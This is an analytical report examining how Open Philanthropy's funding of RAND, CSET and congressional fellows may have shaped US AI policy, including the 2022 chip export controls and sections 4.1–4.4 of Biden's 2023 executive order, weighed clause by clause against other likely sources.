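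### CSET and the three gifts to RAND

CSET received the largest sums. Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to launch it, according to grant text reproduced by the grant-search site Granted AI, and another $42 million in 2021. Grantable also lists a $17.9 million payment from Good Ventures to CSET in 2023. This may be an instalment of the 2021 grant, so adding the three figures could double-count some money.

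RAND's funding is harder to total because journalists and politicians have given different figures for the same year. Politico reported gifts of $5.5 million for AI in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May. In a letter to RAND published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz put the AI funding at $16 million. His footnote cites two Open Philanthropy grant pages. One is for the April gift, which also appears in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. The other, Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, is for $10.5 million awarded in October 2023. So there were three gifts, and Politico left out the October one while Cruz left out the one for biosecurity.

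| Award date | Sum | Purpose | In Politico's count | In Cruz's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training; a research fund | Yes | Yes |
| May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity | Yes | No |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, RAND's graduate school, a China research centre, a research fund | No | Yes |
| Total | $26 million | | $15.5 million | $16 million |

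Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* supports this reading because it lists separate payments of $5.5 million, $10 million and $10.5 million under 2023. Open Philanthropy later reported the biosecurity gift as $14 million, probably because it had added to the original sum.

Biden signed his order on 30 October 2023, and RAND staff helped draft it over the summer. Money awarded in October can hardly have paid for that work, but the April and May gifts could have. Cruz's total is close to the total of the April and May gifts only by coincidence, because he counted the October gift and omitted one for biosecurity, a subject the order also covered.

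An award date is limited evidence. Open Philanthropy gives only the month, and RAND may have known for some time that more money was coming. A grantee that expects a gift has a reason to please the donor before it arrives. Emails about the grant could establish whether RAND expected it. The tax filings cannot, because Grantable gives no months and Good Ventures' accounting year runs from July to June, so a payment listed under "2023" could have been made before or after the signing.

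The payments are also hard to trace to individuals. Open Philanthropy let Jason Matheny decide how to spend all three sums, and he assigned them to programmes. The grant pages do not connect the April gift to Alstott's salary. Another $6 million gift supported RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, apparently the centre that Alstott directed. That gift probably came after 2023, since Grantable shows no payment of that size that year. RAND's spokesperson said strict guidelines keep funders from influencing its analysis. Grantable found $50 million in grants to RAND for 2020–2024, of which Good Ventures supplied $39.3 million. The $50 million excludes RAND's government contracts.

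### Who pays for an official on loan

Documents that the Washington Examiner obtained through a freedom of information request show that Matheny hired Buchanan from CSET while working at the White House. The government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary and benefits, so Open Philanthropy paid nothing for his time at the White House. His IPA assignment therefore differed from the arrangement critics often describe, in which donors place staff in government without the government paying. Open Philanthropy's tie to Buchanan came from its earlier grants to CSET.

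Under an IPA agreement, the host agency may reimburse all, part or none of the salary. Readers therefore cannot tell from the label "IPA" whether a donor paid for an official without seeing that person's agreement.

Horizon, by contrast, pays its fellows from donated money. A fellow on $105,000 who stays for two years costs Horizon $210,000 in salary alone, and the host office pays nothing. Buchanan held a far more powerful post than any fellow, but the donor was paying nothing for him at the time. Ranking people by how much a philanthropy pays for them would therefore put the fellows above Buchanan, who probably had more influence.

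Press accounts of fellows in Congress usually cite the wrong law. Politico and Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* both state that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets nonprofits pay people who work on Capitol Hill. The act (5 U.S.C. 3371–3376) covers assignments to executive agencies, the courts and certain legislative bodies such as the Library of Congress, but does not list senators' offices or congressional committees. Fellows there normally work under House and Senate rules, which allow members to host people whom an outside sponsor pays. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) more accurately describes the IPA as a route for executive-branch officials. The difference matters to researchers because an IPA assignment produces a written agreement that they may be able to obtain under the Freedom of Information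 Act, as happened with Buchanan's, while Congress has exempted itself from that law.

### Cruz's letters

Cruz wrote to the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation, the Federal Trade Commission and the Transportation Department on 1 July 2024, and gave them two weeks to answer. In his letter to Commerce, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, he noted that Biden's order told agencies to take more than 100 actions. The White House said in April 2024 that agencies had met every deadline so far, but they had hired only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz asked who had done the work, and suggested it was fellows brought in under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA).

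Cruz's own letter mentions that agencies could instead have paused other projects or given existing staff extra duties. The evidence for fellows came from the press, including a New York Post report that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and Commerce. Cruz did not offer an agency record of any assignment, which is why he asked for the fellows' names, offices and duties, and a copy of each agreement. Those records would have helped establish who had access, but not what anyone wrote.

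His complaint about transparency was fair. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2022 that the government's personnel office lacked the data to know how often agencies used the IPA. Without a count, nobody can say whether safety-funded people were a large or tiny share of the AI staff on loan. The practice is ordinary. In his letter to the National Science Foundation, also on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, Cruz noted that the foundation had asked for money to help support 1,630 IPA positions, far more than all the fellows Politico had found.

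AI safety funders were not the first to give technology officials outside support. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, summarised earlier Politico reporting that Schmidt Futures, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's philanthropic initiative, had indirectly paid a White House science official's salary while he worked there. Lawyers for the science office urged another staff member to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded. Cruz cited Schmidt's case alongside Moskovitz's. In his letter to RAND, he also called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies did not fund it, and Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic, whatever conflict of interest it created, did not make the philanthropy part of the company.

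### A test case: the chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The restrictions are among the most important American policies on AI, and people with ties to CSET held senior posts while the administration prepared them. They are therefore a good case for testing whether payroll evidence adds anything to a claim about influence.

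The claim for Buchanan rests on the news site Semafor's description of him, quoted in the Washington Examiner, as "one of the key architects" of the Biden administration's effort to restrict chip exports. He was in the White House before October 2022, so the timing is consistent with the claim. In 2020, before he and others from CSET entered government, CSET researchers had published arguments for keeping China dependent on foreign chipmaking equipment. Tarun Chhabra, a former CSET senior fellow, also entered government and ran the technology directorate at the National Security Council.

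But officials with no background at CSET also backed the controls. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. Alan Estevez headed the Commerce bureau that issued the rule, which the bureau justified by citing China's use of such chips for weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses. The Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made with American tools in 2020, and had restricted SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, later that year. An official with no link to AI safety philanthropy could have reached the 2022 policy by extending these earlier restrictions.

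Buchanan's connection with CSET and Georgetown's monthly reimbursement payment would have been the same whether he designed the controls, improved some clauses or simply supported what Sullivan and Estevez had decided. Each therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and does not help establish which role he played.

Buchanan's tie to CSET might still help explain how he got the post. Matheny had led CSET and then recruited from it, so without the centre he might have picked someone else. Matheny's own appointment owes less to Open Philanthropy. He had run IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, before he led CSET with Open Philanthropy's funding, and a new administration could well have wanted him anyway. How much credit Open Philanthropy deserves for the controls depends on whether another specialist in Buchanan's post would have favoured them, which seems quite likely given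 Sullivan's position.

Claims that others influenced the export controls are weaker. Matheny told RAND staff in October 2023 that its analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner. He was most likely referring to Commerce's tightening of the 2022 restrictions that same month. One Horizon fellow studied export controls at the Commerce bureau and another supported them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. But fellows are very unlikely to have shaped the original rule, which appeared in early October 2022. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy was still describing whom the programme would consider, and the first fellowship year ended only in late 2023.

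Press accounts also confuse the October 2022 controls on chip exports to China with the diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, days before leaving office. The diffusion rule sorted the world's countries into groups and capped chip exports to many of them. The Washington Examiner goes from Buchanan's part in restricting exports to China, to a letter in which Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the controls, and then to Trump's decision to rescind "the rule", which was the diffusion rule. Evidence about one rule does not carry over to the other, and Semafor's phrase, as quoted, could refer to either. Anthropic was a large company with a public position on chip exports by 2025, but it had not yet released a product in October 2022, so the suggestion that officials were serving its interests is harder to support for the earlier controls.

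### Agreement before the payment

Open Philanthropy's explanation of its April 2023 gift to RAND fits the defenders' argument that donors often choose people who already agree with them. The funder praised Matheny's work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House, so it knew his record when it made the gift.

The money may still have changed who was giving advice, even if it changed nobody's opinions. Suppose, hypothetically, that a Senate office choosing from the usual candidates has a one in five chance of hiring someone who worries mainly about catastrophic risk, and that a fellowship raises the chance to three in five. Across ten such offices, the expected number of these hires rises from two to six. Payroll records would list the six fellows but wouldn't show that two of them would probably have been there anyway.

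Measuring this would require knowing what applicants believed before they applied, whom Horizon turned down, and whom the host offices would otherwise have hired. The public evidence is much weaker. Horizon has placed nine fellows with Republican congressional offices and six with Democratic ones, by the Washington Examiner's count. A person close to the institute told the paper that fellows' views on export controls and effective altruism vary widely, and some fellows have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. Fellows in Republican and Democratic offices could still agree on AI risk, as members of both parties do, and criticism from some fellows does not show what the typical fellow thinks.

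Tax forms are even less help. In its *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023, Good Ventures Foundation answered "No" when asked whether it had tried to influence legislation or agreed to pay a government official. A foundation can truthfully give that answer and still pay a think tank whose staff later join the government, as CSET's did.

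## Accounts from the drafting of Biden's 2023 executive order

Accounts from people close to the drafting of Executive Order 14110 can reveal more about who wrote its clauses than payment records can. The public accounts come from RAND, an unnamed researcher who objected to RAND's role, and the White House officials who ran the process.

### RAND's part in the drafting

In mid-December 2023, less than seven weeks after Biden signed the order, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that RAND had played a key role in drafting it. He had a recording of an internal RAND meeting and an account from an unnamed AI researcher. RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday gave the organization's account. Later retellings tend to combine these three sources, though each supports a different claim.

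Of these accounts, the recording is the hardest to dispute. In it, Matheny, RAND's chief executive, told his staff a few days before the signing that RAND had helped the White House with the order. Cruz, in the letter to RAND that the Senate Commerce Committee published, wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted" this, an odd description of a remark to employees at an internal meeting. Matheny spoke before the order was public, so he was not answering critics. But the recording is weak evidence of how much RAND contributed, because a chief executive who wants to encourage his staff would probably say much the same whether they had supplied one useful memo or half a section.

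The wider claims rest on Politico's reporting. According to Cruz's summary, Jeff Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in section 4, which covers safety and security. The unnamed researcher quoted by Liberty Nation said RAND had been the "initial recommender for key provisions" when it should only have helped officials with their own priorities, and called this an "influence operation". DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) goes further and says RAND drafted the final documents. Cruz did not repeat that claim, though it would have helped his case, and neither account reproduces a draft.

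In Cruz's paraphrase, Hiday conceded that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. He defended this as RAND's normal work of doing research and sharing it with policymakers. Because RAND was under attack and had good reason to downplay its role, his concession makes it close to certain that RAND proposed something before officials adopted the order. It does not identify the provisions.

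Hiday and the researcher used nearly the same words, but "initial" could mean that RAND suggested a provision before officials had thought of it, in which case the provision might not exist without RAND. It could also describe early suggestions that officials weighed against others and rewrote. The researcher plainly meant that RAND came first. Hiday probably meant early suggestions, since Cruz accused him of minimising. If Hiday meant that RAND came first, he conceded more than the "substantial" drafts would show, because a think tank can write many pages for officials who have already decided what they want.

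Officials who knew Matheny could have asked RAND for help even if Open Philanthropy had never given it money. One of them, Buchanan, whom Matheny had hired into the White House, became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023. But Matheny and Buchanan knew each other from CSET, which Open Philanthropy also funded.

### Section 4.2: who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 contained the order's most direct demands on AI companies. Biden gave the commerce secretary 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports.

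A company developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or one that had shown it intended to, had to keep the government informed about its training runs, including planned ones, and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers. It had to report who owned and held the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model responds, and how it protected them. It also had to share the results of red-teaming, structured attempts to find a system's flaws and dangerous abilities, and describe what it had done to make the model safer.

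NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming under section 4.1. Until it did, companies had to share the results of any tests they had run on four subjects:

- whether the model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and exploit them;
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
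- whether it could replicate or spread itself.

Buchanan later told the Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that the order held companies "accountable to make sure they're actually doing the safety tests". But the interim wording covered tests that a company "has conducted", so a company that had run none would have had no results to send.

Any company or individual that acquired, built or owned a potential large-scale computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and computing power.

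For both duties Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Buchanan called a "wartime authority". The power sits with the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which had issued the chip controls a year earlier. The commerce secretary was to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the director of national intelligence, define which models and clusters counted, and update the definition regularly. Interim thresholds applied in the meantime:

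| Subject of the report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 training operations |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 training operations |
| A computing cluster | Machines in one data centre, linked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second |

A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform the 10^26 operations that made a model reportable in about eleven and a half days. Real training runs fall well short of the maximum, so the cluster threshold covered machines that could train a reportable model in weeks or a few months. At its maximum, the same cluster would pass the biological threshold in about 17 minutes.

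That low threshold for biological models covered models that the order's main definition might have missed. A dual-use foundation model had to be broadly trained and have tens of billions of parameters, while a model trained on DNA uses narrow data and can be much smaller. Someone among the drafters evidently worried about biological models in particular, possibly someone at RAND, which had received a gift for biosecurity in May 2023, or one of the officials responsible for the biosecurity clauses in section 4.4.

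In Section 4.2, Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The interim threshold was again 10^26 operations, this time on a cluster of the size in the table. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have to verify their customers' identities.

The legal basis for these cloud clauses was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over cyberattacks that Barack Obama declared in 2015. Trump extended the emergency measures to cloud services in an order of 19 January 2021, which Biden's order cites. The cloud clauses therefore had a precedent that predates Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts to RAND, although the reports on AI training runs were new.

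Cruz described section 4 as a way to monitor all companies "developing, or even considering developing, an AI model", but the interim thresholds left out nearly all of them. He also argued that the order protected established AI companies, and pointed out that Matheny was one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company. That is a conflict of interest for someone advising on AI rules. Open Philanthropy replied that such rules spare start-ups. This is true of section 4.2, but the reply would be weaker if reporting was meant as a step towards the licensing Alstott had proposed.

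### Section 4.4: biological weapons and DNA made to order

Section 4.4 directed government agencies to address the risk that AI would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, especially biological ones.

The order gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people could misuse AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in consultation with the Energy Department, AI companies, academics and outside model evaluators. The department then had to send the president recommendations for overseeing the training, release and use of risky models. The Defense Department had 120 days to contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine for a study of AI and biosecurity. That study was to cover AI's risks and benefits, and what to do with government-held data on pathogens.

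The more practical clauses concerned synthetic DNA, which specialist companies make to order and a customer could use to assemble something dangerous. The order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 180 days to write a framework encouraging these companies to screen orders and customers and to report worrying activity. NIST was to develop technical specifications with the industry, and Homeland Security was to stress-test the screening and report on it every year.

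Suppliers could ignore the framework, but they would lose customers if they did. Within a further 180 days, agencies that fund life-science research were to require recipients, as a condition of funding, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. Biden could do this without a new statute because the agencies already controlled the grants.

The claim that RAND shaped the screening clauses depends on Politico's broader statement that RAND worked on section 4. Officials had already worked on screening, since the order told the science office to incorporate existing government guidance where appropriate. The funding condition is a better place to look for an outside adviser's influence because it turned advice to suppliers into a rule for their customers.

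### What the companies had already promised

In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris brought the heads of leading AI companies to the White House to discuss voluntary commitments, which the companies made in July. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that they had agreed to independent red-teaming before release, for security threats, bias and discrimination, and to publishing transparency reports on major systems. By June 2024 he counted 15 American companies that had made the commitments. "Then we built on that with the executive order in October," he said.

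Officials' earlier negotiations with companies over safety tests are the best-documented alternative to RAND as the source of section 4.2. They explain the red-teaming part well, since after months of negotiating over tests it would have been natural for officials to ask for the results. They also weaken the case that officials needed any adviser to persuade them that testing mattered.

The companies' commitments do not account for everything in the clause. Buchanan distinguished the two, saying that the order compelled companies to give the government "much more detailed safety testing information", whereas he described the commitments as promises to the public and the president. The commitments included no duty to tell Commerce about a planned training run, no register of computing clusters and no numerical threshold. If RAND influenced section 4.2, it most likely did so through these additions.

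The companies had promised to test for bias and discrimination, but section 4.2 of the order leaves this out, and its four interim subjects are all security matters. A critic could attribute the omission to advisers who care mainly about catastrophe. The legal basis explains it at least as well, since Biden was using a defence statute and would have struggled to justify collecting the results of bias tests under it.

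Others also contributed to the commitments. Buchanan credited civil society with the idea of transparency reports. TheBlaze, citing NBC News, reported that Obama had helped lay the groundwork for the companies to sign up. It also reported that he gave his views on the order to Sullivan and to two other senior aides, Jeff Zients, who ran Biden's White House staff, and Zients's deputy Bruce Reed. An Obama aide told ABC News that the former president had also consulted company leaders, advocates and academics on the administration's behalf.

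### Officials with their own views

Reed oversaw national AI policy as deputy chief of staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Bruce Reed*. His recollections are mostly about the president. Reed told an interviewer quoted by Fortune (2023) that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". The same article describes months of meetings before the drafting, with AI on the agenda at two Cabinet meetings and two meetings of Biden's science advisers. On the Thursday before the signing, Biden and his aides spent 70 minutes on a final review scheduled for 30. At Camp David, Reed and Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and Reed said in a separate Fortune (2023) story that the president "saw plenty more to worry about".

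These stories help explain why Biden wanted a strong order and why it got through the government so quickly, but they explain little about its specific provisions. A president alarmed by a film may be more willing to sign a reporting requirement, but someone else has to set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

In later accounts, Buchanan spoke more directly about the order's text. In December 2024 he was interviewed at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (transcript in CSIS, *International AI Policy*, 2024). The interviewer mentioned a complaint that the executive order and a later memorandum on AI and national security read like the work of two different administrations. Buchanan replied that the same people had written both. He traced the order to the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding White House paper of 2022, and said Alondra Nelson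 and her team at the science office deserved much of the credit for leading work on it. He said the order made a lot of the blueprint's vision "more concrete", with a narrower scope.

RAND does not appear in either of these accounts of the order's origins. This is weak evidence against its influence, because Buchanan had reasons to avoid the subject and would probably have given the same account whether RAND supplied a paragraph or most of section 4.

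The order gave the national-security agencies a role in defining which models and clusters had to be reported, and put them in charge of much of the work under section 4.4. Buchanan had been the National Security Council's director for technology before he became special adviser. The October 2022 chip controls had already treated computing power as a matter of national security, six months before Open Philanthropy's first 2023 gift to RAND. For officials who had spent a year limiting China's access to advanced chips, a register of large American clusters was a small extension of that work. The agencies' roles in the order are evidence only that they had access to the drafting.

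RAND was not the only outside organisation with access. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry, met Biden to discuss regulating AI, as he recounted in NPR's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence* (2023).

### The British summit

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. The UK held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and Harris travelled to Britain for it. Emerson Collective's *Unpacking Biden's AI plan* (2023) calls the order's release "timed strategically".

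The summit explains why the order was signed that week and perhaps why it was drafted so quickly, though Buchanan said Zients and others had decided very early that they could not work at the usual pace of government. It doesn't explain why the order contained a reporting duty instead of, say, another round of promises. The summit could even have increased RAND's influence. Officials had about three months between the July commitments and the summit, which gave them a strong reason to use text that a think tank had already drafted. A slower process would have given rival advisers more time to propose alternatives.

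### The evidence clause by clause

The table applies the ladder of claims to the main parts of the order. It omits the step on funding ties to the institution because Open Philanthropy's April and May 2023 gifts to RAND are the same tie for every clause.

| Provision | Evidence for RAND | Other likely sources | How far up the ladder RAND gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on models and clusters, section 4.2(a)–(b) | Politico's report of drafts for section 4; Hiday's concession about some provisions | July 2023 commitments; security officials behind the chip controls | Input is probable; adoption depends on a comparison of texts |
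| Reports on foreign cloud customers, section 4.2(c)–(d) | Only the general claim about section 4 | Trump's January 2021 order on cloud services | Access; input is possible |
| Biosecurity, section 4.4 | Only the general claim about section 4 | Existing guidance on DNA screening; Homeland Security, Defense and the science office | Access; input is possible |
| Safety-testing standards, section 4.1 | Only the general claim about section 4 | NIST's existing AI Risk Management Framework; the companies' promise to red-team | Access; input is possible |
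| Civil rights | None in these accounts | *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*; Alondra Nelson's team | Access at most |
| Labour | None in these accounts | The administration's stated support for collective bargaining | Access at most |

Cruz claimed that the order also contains all six recommendations that Alstott made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. If so, that would be evidence of adoption, but its strength depends on how closely the two texts match, and Alstott testified after the summer's drafting work.

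The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights has a better-documented link to the order's civil-rights provisions than RAND has to any part of section 4. It was published a year before the order, and the White House text lists it among the steps on which its civil-rights policy builds. Buchanan also publicly credited the team behind it. The team's members worked in government when they wrote it, although one, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, was a computer science professor at Brown University by the time the order was issued. The evidence for RAND's role is an admission in general terms, with no published draft.

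Some of that contrast arises because the blueprint is public, while RAND advised in private. RAND could have had more influence on section 4.2 than the blueprint had on the whole order, and the public evidence would look much the same. The table does rule out the critics' broadest claim, that safety-funded people wrote the order. Even Politico's report concentrates on section 4.

The evidence on labour is thinner. The order made it a principle that workers should have a seat at the table, including through collective bargaining, and that employers should not use AI to undermine rights or worsen jobs. Unions and their allies had obvious reasons to want this, as did Biden, who courted them. In their accounts, Buchanan and Reed do not say who proposed the wording.

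### Records that could settle the matter

Cruz sent his letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024 and asked for answers by 27 September. He asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to name every employee, fellow, contractor and consultant who had worked on the order or advised the government about it before publication. He also asked who had received pay from another organisation for work at RAND since January 2021. Those answers would link individual advisers to both their funding and the order, which neither the grant pages nor Politico's reporting does. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) reports that he also asked for a list of meetings.

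RAND does not appear to have published a reply. When Cruz wrote, he was the senior Republican on a committee that Democrats controlled, so he could not compel RAND to answer. He became its chairman in January 2025, which gives him more leverage if he still wants the answers. Even if RAND answered fully, the committee would need the dated drafts to check its account.

The White House's drafts and emails are presidential records. Under the Presidential Records Act, the National Archives took custody of Biden's when he left office on 20 January 2025, and the public can begin to request them under the Freedom of Information Act five years later, on 20 January 2030. A departing president can restrict certain categories for up to twelve years, in this case until 20 January 2037, including confidential advice between the president and his advisers or among those advisers. Emails between Buchanan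 and Reed about section 4 could easily fall into that category. A memo from RAND, an outside organisation, is a less clear case.

The act lets a congressional committee obtain records before 2030 if it needs them for business within its jurisdiction and cannot get them elsewhere. It also gives the sitting president access for current government business. Cruz's committee or the Trump White House could therefore look for RAND's drafts now, although Biden could object by claiming executive privilege. Either would be looking for material to use against political opponents, so outsiders should want to see whole documents instead of selected quotations.

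Agencies such as Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security may hold copies of drafts that the White House sent them for comment. Anyone can already request agency records, but agencies can usually withhold internal deliberations less than 25 years old, and courts have sometimes extended that protection to advice from outside consultants.

The most useful evidence would be dated copies of RAND's first memo on reporting and the earliest White House outline of section 4.2. If officials had listed training runs and clusters before RAND wrote to them, RAND did not originate the reporting requirement, though it could still have supplied the thresholds. If the memo came first and the outline repeated its unusual features, such as the separate biological threshold, the case that the requirement came from RAND would be much stronger.

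## Comparing texts: RAND's proposals, the executive order and the compute threshold

RAND's drafts for the White House are not public, but anyone can compare its staff's public recommendations with the executive order Biden signed. Researchers who study legislation make this kind of comparison systematically, mainly to find out which bills lobbyists wrote.

### How researchers detect copied law

A program first cuts every document into short overlapping runs of words and picks out pairs of documents that share unusually many of these runs. Researchers discard stock phrases that appear in most bills, since these would link otherwise unrelated texts. A second program aligns each remaining pair with a technique biologists developed to compare DNA. It adds points for each word the two texts share in the same order, subtracts points for words that only one of them contains, and reports the passage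 with the highest score.

The clause on training runs in Biden's order can serve as an example, with two points added for each matching word and one subtracted for each extra word. The order set the threshold at "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". California's SB 1047 repeats all 12 words of that phrase, so it scores 24. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 sets it at "greater than 10^26 computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)". Its best alignment with the order starts at "greater than", matches seven words and skips three, so it scores 14 − 3 = 11. A score of 24 on so short a passage points to copying, while 11 could come from a paraphrase or simply from two people describing the same thing.

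*Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2015) used text alignment to find earlier bills whose language ended up in the Affordable Care Act. The best-known study of outside drafting is *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity. The reporters compared nearly a million state bills with model legislation written by companies and interest groups. They found that legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from models over eight years, and that more than 2,100 of these became law.

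Long identical passages show that two texts have a common source, which may be one of the two or a third document. Dates help establish the direction of borrowing, but not whether the source influenced the decision to act, because a legislator who has already decided may look for wording afterwards. Comparing texts also misses advice that a government lawyer has rewritten in legal language, which is how most advice would enter an executive order.

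### Six recommendations beside the order

Cruz's claim that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's September 2023 testimony rests on a footnote in his letter to RAND, which the Senate Commerce Committee published. In the footnote, he tells readers to compare the two documents but does not match any recommendation to a clause in the order.

Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, asked for rules on computing clusters, on the security and testing of frontier models, on sharing information about safety problems, and on the sale and screening of synthetic genes. A text-matching program would find almost no wording shared with the executive order. For example, Alstott wrote of "know-your-customer" rules and "gene synthesis", and the order uses neither phrase. Any match has to be judged by reading the two texts and comparing their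 substance.

That judgement also needs to account for what others had already proposed or promised. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the companies' commitments of July 2023. Eight more companies had joined by 12 September, a week before Alstott testified (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). In 2010, the Department of Health and Human Services had published voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders. Earlier in 2023, *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2023) had urged the British government to make providers of computing power check their largest customers.

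| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Earlier versions | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators of large clusters report them, secure them and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation | Owners report clusters; identity checks and reports on customers' training runs cover foreign cloud customers only; no duty to secure a cluster | Customer checks in the response to the UK review | Partial |
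| Developers training models with more than 10^26 operations protect them from theft and leaks | Developers above the same threshold report what protection they have | Companies' promise to protect unreleased model weights | Partial |
| Independent assessors review frontier models before, during and after training, and unsafe models can be held back | Developers report the results of red-teaming; no independent review, no power to hold a model back | Companies' promise of internal and external red-teaming | Partial |
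| Companies and agencies get a safe harbour for sharing safety and security problems | Nothing for AI developers | Companies' promise to work towards sharing information | None |
| Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines must know their customers | A voluntary framework includes customer screening; recipients of federal research money must buy from suppliers that follow it | 2010 guidance | Partial |
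| Suppliers must screen synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for danger | The same framework covers dangerous sequences; no length specified | 2010 guidance | Partial |

Cruz was right that the order dealt with nearly every subject on Alstott's list, but wrong that it captured all six proposals. On five of them, Biden chose a weaker duty or applied it to fewer people, and the order omits the sixth, the safe harbour. The nearest thing to it is a programme for tracking clinical errors caused by AI in hospitals, which is unrelated to frontier developers.

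Alstott's preference attainment score is 2.5 out of 6, or about 42%, if a full match earns one point and a partial match earns half a point. He would score five if the order only had to address the same subject, and zero if it had to impose an equivalent duty. A critic and a defender could therefore each choose a defensible rule that gives a score supporting their view.

The duty to report clusters is the closest match, and the only one without a precedent in either the companies' promises or the 2010 guidance. Alstott suggested a threshold of 10,000 advanced chips, whereas the order set it at 10^20 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs between 1 and 4 × 10^15 operations per second, depending on the precision of the arithmetic and how one counts. The order's threshold therefore corresponds to between 25,000 and 100,000 of those chips. The order's separate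 threshold for biological models does not appear in the testimony.

The closest match to any part of section 4.2 is the companies' list of subjects for red-teaming. It has five entries: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyber capabilities; the effects of tool use; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias. The order's interim list has the first four in the same sequence, though it narrows the weapons entry to biological ones. Some of the phrasing is also close: the companies promised to study how systems "can lower barriers to entry" for weapons, and the order refers to "lowering the barrier to entry". Alstott's testimony contains no such list. Whoever drafted this part of the order almost certainly worked from the commitments or from notes used to prepare them. RAND could have helped with the commitments too, but that is a different claim from the one Cruz made.

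Timing also weakens Cruz's comparison, because Alstott testified after RAND had spent the summer working on the order. His testimony may repeat what RAND had told the White House in private, in which case the similarities are weak evidence of what RAND drafted. But if he had seen a draft order, he may have recommended what he knew it would contain, and the order would then have influenced the testimony. Officials had also announced their direction before he testified, when the White House described the July commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and promised further executive action.

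### The missing licence

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Alstott circulated a licensing proposal in Congress in April 2023, meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. Matheny also recommended licensing, to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. Alstott's proposal went much further than the order, which contains no licensing requirement.

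If RAND had been free to write section 4 of the order as it liked, it would probably have included a licence requirement or something close to it. Alstott still supported the idea in September. His proposed review of frontier models, which could hold models back, closely resembles a licence, and he compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. The absence of a licence requirement is therefore evidence against the stronger versions of the claim that RAND wrote the order.

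The lack of a licensing requirement in the executive order is weaker evidence against the claim that RAND shaped parts of it. Alstott had addressed the April proposal to Congress, which could create a licensing system by statute. Biden was relying on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president firmer authority to demand information from companies than to forbid them to train a model. An adviser who understood that would have proposed a reporting requirement to the White House and licensing to Congress.

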